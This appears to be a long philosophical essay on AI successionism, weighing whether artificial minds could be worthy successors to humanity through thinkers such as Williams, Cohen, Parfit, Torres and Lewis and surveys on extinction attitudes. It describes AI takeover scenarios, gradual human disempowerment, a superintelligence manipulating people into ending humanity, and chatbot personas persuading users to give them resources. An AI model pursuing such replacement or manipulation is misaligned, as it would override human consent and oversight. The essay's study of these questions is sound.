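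Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, asks his guests what would make a posthuman intelligence a "worthy successor", meaning one that deserves to steer the future. Carlsmith answered that it would be a civilisation growing in wisdom, with AI helping us think more clearly, rather than a single entity that replaced us. His answer is about the direction in which a civilisation is going, rather than the traits it has at one time.

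Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, would let an algorithm decide which values our successors share with us. They imagine a slow disaster that humanity can't survive, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses. Our successors would be humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, an idea they take from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes a robot can replace her dying daughter. There would be too few robots to copy everyone, so the algorithm would choose whom to copy and which traits all the robots should have. Lavazza and Vilaça expect it to choose rationality, an aversion to harming others, and a liking for the things that humans like.

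Lavazza and Vilaça prefer an algorithm to a vote because people disagree so much about religion, culture and politics, and because nobody could correct a mistake after we were gone. People could vote to use the algorithm, which could draw on far more evidence than voters can. It might also allow for a good society's need for a mixture of people. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that a population of kind and submissive Klaras would be the best possible.

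An algorithm can't find the best traits until someone defines "best". Lavazza and Vilaça suggest training it on general characteristics such as non-violence and helpfulness to others, so its trainers would already have made the most important choice. Voting on those characteristics would bring back the disagreements the algorithm was meant to avoid.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler wonders whether it would be better to put the effort into preventing extinction instead. Lavazza and Vilaça hope that a network of successors could stop a hostile superintelligence from interfering with their plan. Erler replies that a network strong enough to do that should also be able to stop the superintelligence from killing us.

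Requiring general traits rules out some terrible successors but not others. The lake-diggers are conscious individuals who could write beautiful poetry about lakes and develop an excellent science of shorelines, but they would still let a child drown.

### One successor, four answers

Suppose artificial minds called the weavers, whose ancestors ran textile mills, have settled nearly all the galaxies within reach. There are billions of them, each a conscious individual with friends, jokes and songs. They keep every promise and leave humans in peace. Above all, they want the universe to contain as many knots as possible, whether or not anyone looks at them. They discuss every philosophical question except whether knots matter, because they remove any doubts about that from their children's minds.

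| What has to carry over | Are the weavers good enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The content of our values | No | They use most of the universe for something we think is pointless |
| Our way of reflecting | No | They never question their main aim |
| Willingness to cooperate | Yes | They keep their promises and leave others in peace |
| A few general traits | Yes | They are conscious individuals with art, science and some philosophy |

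Now suppose the weavers allow the question, consider it carefully for ten thousand years, and still want knots. They would then satisfy people who care only about how our descendants reflect. A realist would have to consider that knots might really be important, and might look for other minds that reached the same conclusion without loving knots to begin with. An anti-realist could say that the weavers reasoned perfectly well from values we don't share.

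Their willingness to cooperate could still make the future much better by our standards. Suppose humans own 2 per cent of the galaxies and want as many happy minds as possible. They offer their galaxies to the weavers, on condition that the weavers tie all their knots in computer cable that can run happy minds. If using cable reduces the number of knots by 1 per cent, the weavers would go from 98 per cent of the knots they could have to 99 per cent, so they should accept. There would then be happy minds in every galaxy. But if using cable halves the number of knots, the weavers would fall from 98 per cent to 50 and should refuse, and the humans would have only their own 2 per cent to fill with happy minds.

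## Whether humanity itself should continue, apart from its values

The humans who bargained with the weavers wanted the universe to contain happy minds, but they didn't ask for any of them to be human. Many people would ask for that. Suppose that people gradually stop having children, and the last human dies of old age in the year 3000. Forty and others like it remain. They look after our libraries, live by the best of our values and are very happy. Nobody has died early, but some philosophers think that something valuable has still been lost. They disagree about what that is, and so about which descendants could preserve it.

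### Benevolent aliens

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2008) imagines the arrival of aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects that humans would divide into collaborators and resisters. He then supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never get better until we are gone. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree, and they couldn't be sure that any reluctance they felt wasn't one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

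Williams doesn't believe that humans matter to the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter or not. Humans matter to humans, and he thinks the resisters need nothing more. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking what they are like. He takes this to show that we already have an ethical idea of loyalty to our species. We rarely spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

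Critics call this speciesism. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the word dates from the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer, who made it popular, defines it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. The word deliberately recalls racism and sexism. Williams answers that racists challenged to justify themselves usually fell back on false claims about intelligence or character. People who help someone because "she's human" don't usually offer a further reason, and don't seem to need one. He admits that this might only show how deep the prejudice goes.

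In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against two critics. Asked which side he is on, Singer replies, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever decide that removing us was the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery. But if that really were the case, he thinks we should accept the verdict.

Julian Savulescu objects that belonging to a species is morally arbitrary, because it depends only on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He thinks we should care about persons, meaning beings with capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. He thinks we would hardly mind discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon rather than carbon. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species has no moral weight. He argues that the everyday idea of a human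 being is much older than genetics, and that we would go on applying it to our silicon neighbours.

That is a good reply, but it makes Williams less useful to anyone who wants to exclude artificial minds. If the silicon neighbours are human because they have always shared our lives, then an uploaded woman who keeps her job, her friends and her sense of humour may be human too. Ines is certainly human, the moon-keeper is not, and an artificial mind that grew up in a human family would be a hard case.

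Williams also argues that we shouldn't try to judge humanity from a wholly impartial standpoint. Some philosophers picture an ideal observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and gives it equal weight. Williams thinks that if we felt what such an observer felt, even for a few seconds, we would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu answer that the observer would feel the world's happiness as well. Grau doubts that this would much comfort any mind that could remain sane. But a nurse might find it unbearable to feel the pain of every patient in her hospital at once, and that wouldn't show that the patients would be better off dead. The thought experiment shows that we couldn't live as ideal observers, but not that an impartial judgement would be wrong.

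The aliens would also impose their plan on living people who object to it. Someone who believes in universal principles could resist without appealing to loyalty, on the ground that it is wrong to kill or brainwash any person, human or not. That objection doesn't apply to the peaceful ending, where people choose to have no children. The peaceful ending also has no conflict between sides, since Forty is not an invader and some people might feel as loyal to it as to their grandchildren.

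### How much loyalty could justify

Savulescu has since explored a weaker kind of loyalty with two colleagues in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016). They start from the ordinary thought that you may save your drowning brother rather than two strangers, but may not save one stranger rather than two because he has the same skin colour as you. They suggest that favouring someone is justifiable only if it comes from a relationship that is valuable in itself, so they ask whether being fellow humans is such a relationship.

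They test this by changing who is in the burning building. If one room contains a permanently unconscious human and another contains a kindly alien with all the capacities of a person, they think you must save the alien. If both rooms contain persons but only one is human, it seems permissible to choose the human. They think this could be because only humans share the history in which our species developed language, culture and the other capacities that set us apart.

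They accept that this is a weak reason. It applies only after we have met our stronger duties to persons of every kind, so it works rather like a tie-breaker. It might justify having human children if artificial ones would live about equally well, but it could hardly outweigh the eightfold gain in welfare in the worked example about Shiller's argument.

It is also unclear whom the shared history excludes. Nobody alive today helped to invent language or tame fire. We share that history by inheriting its results, and an upload inherits nearly all of them. Even an AI that learned from human books inherits some. Modified humans would have as strong a claim to that history as we do, and artificial minds would have a stronger claim the more of our culture they inherited.

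### Work that other people will finish

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason for wanting successors that doesn't depend on taking sides. *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) uses "the afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after we die. Scheffler asks you to imagine learning that you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He also uses the scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody in that scenario dies early, but the living know that no one will follow them.

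Scheffler expects that in either case many of us would lose interest in much of what we now do. It would seem pointless to begin research on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years, and people might also be less enthusiastic about writing novels, reforming the law or handing on a tradition. If so, the value we find in our lives depends heavily on strangers who don't exist yet. Most of us carry on with our projects even though we are confident that we will die, but we might not if we were equally confident that everyone else was about to disappear.

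Whether alien descendants could carry on our projects depends on the project. A mathematician could be content to leave an unfinished proof to almost any mind that cared about mathematics. Cancer researchers need descendants who can get cancer, so Ines's generation would already have less use for their work. A novelist needs readers who can understand jealousy or homesickness, and a priest may need people who can take part in the same ritual. Forty could continue most of this work. The lake-diggers have the right feelings but might flood a cathedral to improve a shoreline, and the moon-keeper would have no use for any of it.

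Scheffler's argument therefore requires some continuity of values, but only for a while. He discusses the scene in *Annie Hall* where the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. We laugh because the end is so far off. If today's projects need people for the next few centuries, they would lose nothing if humanity slowly became unrecognisable over the next hundred thousand years, because each generation would still have successors who understood its work. But if moon-keepers replaced us in 2060, a great many projects would lose their point at once.

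In a reply printed in the same book, Susan Wolf doubts that people facing the end would remain so dejected. She thinks they might recover and find that caring for one another still mattered. Even if Scheffler is right about how we would feel, his argument can't establish whom we should want to come after us. People who had learned to love artificial children might work for them as happily as we work for ours.

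### Keeping a good thing rather than trading it for a better one

Suppose Michelangelo had carved his *David* from a unique material, and later saw that he could make an even more beautiful *Eve* by destroying it. Someone who wanted the world to contain as much beauty as possible should tell him to go ahead. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) uses this example to explain why the philosopher G. A. Cohen would have kept the *David*. Cohen thought we should be biased in favour of valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. If we would always make the swap, we value the beauty but not the statue itself.

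Cohen distinguished two reasons for keeping a thing. It may have particular value, because it is this valuable thing and not another. It may also have personal value, because of its relation to us, as a wedding dress has for the woman who wore it. He thought human beings have both, because they are valuable creatures and "they are us". He would not have used genetics to remove all our bad features, even envy, partly because those features belong to the package we cherish.

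Cohen accepted some changes. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity without having to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues argue that the college could install electricity in a week without losing its identity, while a glass tower in the main quad would damage that identity however slowly it was built. They conclude that being gradual is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to respect what exists. They prefer to ask whether a change is "organic", meaning roughly that it doesn't break our sense of a shared heritage, though they admit that the idea is hard to define.

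On this test, modified humans can satisfy Cohen if the changes are of the right kind. Ines probably passes, since a treatment that slows ageing would help conserve abilities we value. Minsky's route from flesh to machine seems to fail, since Cohen described a man who keeps replacing defective parts of his body and brain with perfect artificial ones, and called the scene ghastly. Pugh and his colleagues are less sure that it is ghastly. Newly designed artificial minds would be in the position of the *Eve*, because making them would not preserve us, however good they were.

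Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could justify a replacement, though we should still regret what we had lost. He did not say how large the gain must be. If existing things counted 1.5 times as much as new ones, successors eight times as good would easily outweigh existing humans. We would need to count existing humans more than eight times as much to reverse that result. Cohen's bias also gives no reason to stop a better thing from existing alongside the old one. If there were enough material for both statues, he would have had no objection to the *Eve*.

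Pugh and his colleagues also point out that future humans don't exist yet, any more than future machines do. If we should favour existing things, we may have more reason to extend the lives of people now alive than to have children. Cohen's argument supports continuing humanity only if humanity itself is an existing thing, like a college, which survives as its members come and go. That view is not absurd, but many people find it easier to care about a college than about a species.

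Cohen's bias would also let us stop the endless series of replacements that Shiller's argument seemed to lead to. Once Forty and its kind existed and were flourishing, they too would be valuable existing things, and that would be a reason not to replace them.

### Humanity as an end in itself

Johann Frick's paper "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not merely as a means. Frick thinks that the right response to a thing with final value includes wanting it to survive, so even people who see no reason to create happy beings have a reason to want humanity to continue. We can want humanity to survive without wanting as many people as possible, just as we can want tigers to survive without wanting a trillion of them.

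Frick bases humanity's value on capacities such as language, rational thought, moral understanding and the making of art and science. Modified humans could keep all of these. Artificial minds might have them too, perhaps to a higher degree. If these capacities are what count, then a world where Forty survives and we don't would still contain something with the same kind of value.

But something may still be lost if successors replace humanity. If every Welsh speaker switched to a richer language, they could express everything they did before, but the end of Welsh would still be a loss. Inventing a thousand new languages wouldn't make up for it, and similarly, the fact that artificial minds could be more varied than ours doesn't answer this worry. The loss might be easy to avoid, however, since keeping a small human population would take very little of the successors' resources, as the earlier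 worked example showed.

### Preferring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery argued against successionism in 2025 without claiming that humanity has any special value. She agrees that it would be hard to defend a definition of value that requires biological humans. Her objection comes from a preference for her own kind. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She feels the same way about humanity. She would think it worth trying to build a good AI successor if our extinction were almost certain, but she objects to people who would choose one because it is better than us.

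Panickssery says that biology has hardwired this preference into her. One reader replied that biology had also hardwired a wish to hurt opponents, which the reader works hard to suppress. Another thought the comparison unfair, because aggression interferes with our other aims and preferring humans need not. The first reader answered that preferring humans might do so too, if a world full of humans left no room for many other kinds of happy mind. Both are right that the origin of a preference doesn't settle whether to keep it. People approve of family love when they reflect on it, but they put limits on it. A father may spend his savings on his daughter but not steal another child's kidney for her. A preference for humanity with similar limits would let us go on having children but not let us mistreat artificial minds that already existed.

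A preference also gives no reason to someone who doesn't share it. Panickssery accepts this, since it would be odd to tell other people that they ought to prefer her family to theirs. She relies on most humans wanting humanity to continue. But an AI could prefer its own kind in the same way, and if a preference needs no justification, neither does the AI's. Humans and AIs would then have to bargain or fight over who got what.

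Some people feel no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the machines of that time. The comparison with families partly supports them. Ten generations from now, each of your descendants could have 1,024 ancestors from your generation, and few people feel much love for relatives that distant. But if each generation cares about its own children, perhaps humanity can last indefinitely without anyone caring about the year 12,000.

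Another defence of Panickssery's view is that we wrong nobody by never creating AIs. But the same is true of possible human children, so the reason to choose humans still has to come from what people now alive want. Those wants might change. One reader would accept successors only after meeting them and feeling the joy of watching a child play and learn, and thought that some artificial minds might inspire even more love than humans do. Adoptive parents show that people can love a child as their own without a biological tie.

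### One acceptable step at a time

Panickssery does accept extremely gradual improvement, in which each generation descends from the last and has its approval. Our own evolution from apes was something like this. She contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over. The llamas might be better than humans, but they would not be descended from the chimps.

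Her critics asked about a faster version of the same process, in which a computer simulates her family and all their descendants at enormous speed and the last generation comes out to repopulate the world. She thinks this might be all right if the simulation were accurate and everybody in it lived a full and real life, because she values each person in the chain, not only the last. She is less sure whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own remote descendant, but she thinks she might if she could reflect carefully and approve of every step.

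But each generation can approve of the next without the first approving of the last. Suppose each generation keeps 90 per cent of the values of the one before, and people accept any descendants who share at least 80 per cent of theirs. Everyone will accept their children and their grandchildren, who share 81 per cent of their values, but reject their great-grandchildren, who share 73 per cent. After twenty-two generations, or about 550 years, only about a tenth of the original values will remain, even though every generation accepted its own children.

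A chain like this could end with the lake-diggers. One generation bans building near lakes because the views are beautiful. Its children ban boats, its grandchildren ban swimming, and some later generation forbids rescuers from stepping on the bank. Each change seems small to people who grew up with the one before. But if the lake-diggers' society is terrible, reaching it in small steps doesn't make it good.

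The first generation's horror doesn't settle the question either. One of Panickssery's readers said that changes between 2010 and 2025 would have appalled their younger self, who fought against them for months, but that they now fully endorse the result. We have more reason to call the result an improvement if people accepted each step for reasons that would also have persuaded the first generation, as in Carlsmith's example of Aristotle and slavery.

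Small steps do make it easier to correct mistakes. Suppose a hundred changes separate us from our remote descendants, and each has a 1 per cent chance of ruining everything. If we make all hundred at once, the chance of ruin is 63 per cent. If we make them one by one, and notice and undo nine mistakes out of ten, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The lower figure depends on people still being able to recognise a mistake after making it, which the lake-diggers' ancestors could not do.

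### What Parfit's view of survival implies

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asks a similar question about a single person and distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links to your past self, such as remembering what you did or carrying out what you intended. It is strong if there are at least half as many of these links as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of strong connections. At ninety you may have few direct links to yourself at five, but you are continuous with that child through the days between.

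Parfit thinks these relations are what matter in survival, and that being the same person does not matter in itself. He imagines that surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and that both of the resulting people remember his life. They can't both be him, because they are two people. But he has the same relations to each of them that he would have had if only that one had woken up, so he thinks the operation would not be as bad as death.

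If something like this is true of humanity, we should care how much of our culture, memory and purposes reaches our descendants, not whether they belong to our species. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thinks it can be reasonable to care less about your own distant future because you will have fewer links to it. We might likewise care less about remote descendants than about near ones, without regarding the change as a catastrophe. Sudden replacement by the moon-keeper would break both relations, while Forty would keep much of both, especially if it had once been an ordinary person.

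However, the survival of a species differs from the survival of a person in several ways. A person who approves of a change in themselves usually has to live with it, but when a generation approves of a change in its descendants, the descendants have to live with it. Much of what we want from our own survival is to have more experiences, and a species has no experiences of its own. Its members will die whether or not their great-grandchildren are human, so a large change between generations need not shorten anyone's life.

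Division is also far more common for a species than for a person. One population can stay much the same while another becomes something new. Parfit had to explain what happens to one man when two people have an equal claim to be him, but humanity could have both kinds of descendant, as long as neither crowded out the other.

### What the public thinks about extinction

Parfit also devised a test of how much people care about humanity's survival. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert's blog post about his experiments, gives the original version, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than that between the first and second, because only the third destroys the whole future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

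In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction by asking people about a hypothetical catastrophe that kills either 80 or 100 per cent of humanity. They counted a participant as finding extinction uniquely bad if that person thought the deaths of the last 20 per cent made a bigger difference than the deaths of the first 80. Some participants answered the question in this form. Others read about zebras instead of humans, about a catastrophe that sterilised people without killing them, or about the same deaths with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. A final group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than today in every conceivable way.

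These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order:

| Participants | Plain question | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 British adults | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 American adults | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 77% |
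| 71 people whose top cause is reducing existential risk | 86% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right about the plain question. But a short reminder roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, so many people's first answers may not be their considered ones. The prospect of a wonderful future raised that share further. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future thought extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Much of the concern therefore seems to be about how good the lost future would have been, and successors might also be able to create a good future.

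None of the conditions included successors or transformed humans. The sterility condition comes closest to Scheffler's infertile world and to the peaceful ending with Forty, since nobody dies early. Without the deaths, British participants were twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The increase among Americans was smaller and not quite statistically significant. But people in this condition had no reason to imagine that anybody would come after us. In the wonderful-future condition, participants were also told that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever. Someone who objected to that loss might or might not be satisfied with artificial minds who kept our knowledge and culture.

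A newer set of studies leaves the same gap. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within the next hundred years. Between 66 and 70 per cent of each sample said it would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. On average, people thought even an extinction without suffering would be bad, though a painful one would be worse.

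Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. The most popular were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. Successors who kept our science and art could prevent most of the first, and a peaceful ending would avoid the third. The second is ambiguous, because people might or might not count Forty as a future generation. To find out, researchers would have to describe two futures with equal happiness, knowledge and culture, one with humans and one without, and ask people whether the difference matters.

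## Whether the way the change comes about can make it wrong

Asked why extinction would be bad, many Americans in the last of those surveys chose the pain of the people who died. That is an objection to how humanity would end, so it applies whatever comes afterwards. A future can be excellent even if it was wrong to bring it about, just as a hospital can save lives even if somebody stole the money to build it. People could also treat one another decently and still leave behind a future worth very little.

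### Going extinct and being extinct

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres separates going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Torres thinks nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or die early against their will. According to equivalence views, the badness of extinction is just the badness of going extinct. Torres holds such a view, with some qualifications.

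On further-loss views, being extinct would also be bad, because the world would lack happy people, art, science or anyone who could act for moral reasons. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than carrying on, perhaps because human life contains so much suffering or because we harm other species so much. Most pro-extinctionists still oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks being born is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by having no children.

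Suppose a catastrophe kills more and more people over the course of a week. People on all sides would mostly agree that each death makes it worse, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. On an equivalence view, the badness stops growing. On a further-loss view, it jumps, and on a pro-extinctionist view, things start to improve.

Torres then asks what each side would think if a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human, caused our extinction. It might convince everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity would die out over about 120 years. Or it might attack us with drones and engineered germs.

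| View | Everyone freely stops having children | The AI kills everyone violently |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Extremely bad, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further-loss | Very bad, because of what the world loses | Extremely bad, and for many the loss is far worse than the deaths |
| Pro-extinctionist (most versions) | Very good | The killing is extremely bad, but the world is better afterwards |

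The difference in the middle column is an old one. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everybody refused to have children.

Torres also considers an AI that kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Equivalence theorists would disagree with each other about this case. Those who follow the ancient philosopher Epicurus think death can't harm the person who dies, because nobody is left to be harmed, so they might find nothing bad in it. But this view would also mean that a painless murder does its victim no harm, which seems a good reason to doubt it.

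Torres's main question is about an AI with no moral worth. If Forty and others like it survived us, the equivalence theorist's answers would stay the same, because they don't depend on what happens afterwards. The further-loss theorist's answers might change completely. Forty's kind would make up for the loss of happy lives and of science, though not for the loss of humanity itself if that matters for its own sake. Good successors can therefore remove many of the reasons to think our being extinct would be bad, but not the reasons against killing us.

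Someone who only adds up welfare may still think they outweigh it, as the worked example about Shiller's argument showed. People who think there are things we may not do to others, however large the benefit, would reject that calculation.

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres reviews too little of the literature to show that philosophers lack a good framework, and that it is unclear why these three views count as the main ones. Vilaça also suspects that exotic threats like superintelligence distract people from threats supported by better evidence. Torres describes Vilaça and Lavazza's plan for robot successors as a kind of "digital eugenics".

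Vilaça is right about the label, because the plan is for a humanity that is already doomed and doesn't recommend replacing anybody. The complaint about evidence matters less, because Torres doubts that superintelligence will kill us and asks only how bad it would be if it did. It also makes sense to have three views, since an empty world must be worse than ours, better, or neither. But people hold each view for very different reasons, and those reasons determine whether successors would satisfy them.

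### Three histories with the same ending

Suppose that in the year 3000 no humans are left, and Forty's kind live happily throughout the galaxy. This could have happened in several ways. Perhaps machines killed everyone in 2100, and the machines' descendants slowly became as kind as Forty. Perhaps people chose to have no children, as Shiller recommends, and the last of them died of old age. Or perhaps nobody attacked us or chose this result, but people let machines take over one job after another until humans had no influence left, and then humans dwindled as the economy stopped providing for them. The world of 3000 is equally good in all three histories.

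In the violent history, 8 billion people lose perhaps forty years of life each, or 320 billion years in all. None of them agreed to this, and the kindness of the killers' remote descendants doesn't compensate any of them. A violent takeover would be wrong in itself, and it would also be evidence that the future will be bad, because machines willing to kill everyone for their resources are unlikely to found a gentle civilisation.

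The peaceful history may wrong nobody. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, approaches the question as a contractualist, someone who thinks an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She lists four possible objections to extinction: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain or early death, and traumatise the living. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, because people who will never exist can't complain, and the loss of civilisation isn't in itself a complaint that any particular person has.

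Her view leaves much to check, because even a gentle extinction could be hard on the people who live through it. Torres points out that in ordinary disasters we comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world, and nobody could say that to the last generation. Benatar even thinks that creating a few more people might be justified to make the final years less miserable. Forty's kind could provide nursing and company, but they might not relieve the grief of people who had wanted grandchildren.

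Everyone would also have to agree. A couple doesn't need anyone's permission to remain childless, but a majority has no right to make that choice for the minority. If 99 per cent of people want humanity to end and the rest want children, humanity cannot end peacefully unless the rest change their minds.

How people come to change their minds matters too. Torres imagines an AI with a superhuman talent for manipulation, but thinks equivalence theorists would have no objection if it won people over with good arguments and without coercion. But listeners might not be able to tell good arguments from manipulation. One test is whether the AI could have talked the same people into having ten children each. If it could, their agreement would show how persuasive the AI was, and would hardly count as consent. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, points out that some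 personas of the chatbot ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though the chatbot had not necessarily made any progress in moral philosophy.

The remaining history comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. Once machines can do these things better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A state that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens content. Those who refuse to replace people with machines lose out to those who replace them. Citizens could try to protect themselves by voting, but the companies that profit from the change could use their wealth to influence voters and politicians.

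Suppose each of 100 countries can let AI run its civil service. A country that does so gains 3 units, but it also weakens people's influence everywhere, so each country loses 0.1 units. Each country is better off by 2.9 if it goes ahead, whatever the others do. But when all 100 have done it, each has gained 3 and lost 10, so all of them are worse off by 7, even though every government chose freely.

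People can therefore agree to each step without agreeing to the result. It is also hard to say who has wronged whom, as with air pollution. No single driver poisons a city, but the people who breathe the air can fairly blame a government that could have set limits and didn't. Similarly, people alive today might reasonably demand a warning about where the small steps are leading and a way to stop before it is too late.

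Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe. If Forty's kind made splendid use of the galaxy, our disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe in the sense used here, because most of the possible value would survive. But billions of people would still have lost their say over their own future without agreeing to it.

### Ruling over people who come later

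People now alive can at least refuse a change to their values, but we can't ask our descendants what they would like to value before we have made or raised them. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that choosing descendants' values for them could make one generation the ruler of all later ones.

Lewis starts with the idea that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. A generation that changes the world also changes what later generations can do and what they come to want. He then imagines an age, perhaps the hundredth century, that learns to give its descendants whatever character it likes. Those descendants would have wonderful machines, but that age would already have decided how they would use them. Only a small minority in that age, whom Lewis calls the conditioners, would hold this power, so the conquest of nature would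 end in the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young. The conditioners differ in having greater power and in no longer believing in any moral law above themselves. Lewis calls this law the Tao and thinks cultures everywhere have recognised it. A Roman father who sincerely taught his son that it was noble to die for one's country was passing on what he took to be the truth, as an old bird teaches a young one to fly. A father who didn't believe it, but taught it because it was useful for his son to believe it, would be more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

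Carlsmith thinks Lewis's worry applies to people who want to align AI. Many of them expect that someone this century may be able to set the values that guide the future, and many doubt that objective moral truths exist. A worldwide vote wouldn't remove the problem. Torres mentions Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. If all 8 billion people now alive voted on those people's values, there would be one voter for every 62,500 people affected.

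Carlsmith thinks Lewis is right to be concerned if there is an objective moral law. People who had stopped believing in it might turn humanity into something hollow or grotesque. Even if they happened to choose well, they would be imposing their own wishes on their descendants, whereas people who believed in the law would see themselves and their descendants as bound by the same standard.

But Lewis has little to offer if there is no such law. He says that without a belief in objective value, all rule is tyranny. Carlsmith replies that this gives us a reason to be frightened, but no evidence that objective value exists. Lewis's claim would also make every parent a tyrant. A small child doesn't yet have settled values, so someone has to help form him. A mother who teaches her son to share can't first find out whether he is selfish at heart. Carlsmith concedes, though, that anti-realists find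 it hard to explain how moral argument differs from conditioning when two people disagree about what ultimately matters.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis also confuses changing somebody's values with deciding who will exist. The earlier example of diverting a boulder to create Bill instead of Sally illustrated this difference. Carlsmith says that choosing whom to create doesn't make that person any less free. Suppose we create someone who loves joy and give him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. We know he will choose joy, but on Carlsmith's view he is still free, because he can think for as long as he likes and nobody is forcing him. Similarly, if you learned that some powerful being had created you because you would want what you now want, you would still be as free as before to leave your job and join a circus.

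This convincingly answers the claim that our descendants would be slaves merely because we chose their values, but it doesn't show that we may choose any values we like. Suppose a company creates a mind that loves cleaning the company's offices and would hate to do anything else. It is glad to exist and does what it wants, but many people would feel that the company had used it. Carlsmith says that his distinction doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to align AIs. Lewis's contrast between the old bird and the poultry-keeper is useful here, even without the Tao, because it draws attention to whom the values are meant to benefit. A mother teaches her son to share mostly for his sake and for the sake of the people he will live with, whereas the company chose the cleaner's values for its own sake.

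Leaving later values alone for fear of being a conditioner is also a choice made for other people. If Hanson and Assadi are right about drift and competition, our descendants would get their values from whatever helped earlier minds spread, or from anyone less scrupulous who was willing to influence them. They would have no more say in this than in a plan we made for them.

A more modest aim would be to give descendants lives worth living and the ability to reconsider what we taught them. The weavers fail to do this because they remove any doubts about knots from their children's minds. Even under this aim, anyone who wants later generations to stay free has to try to protect at least their wish to question their values. A generation free to change all its values can give up that wish, just as a country whose constitution permits any amendment can vote to abolish voting.

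### Who is choosing now

Lewis thought the conditioners were thousands of years away, but some people think they already work in the AI industry. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

A successionist gathering in New York in September 2025 shows how far apart some insiders and the public are. Sigal Samuel attended it and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether something else might carry it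 better. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that only a select group of people would survive a merger with AI. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

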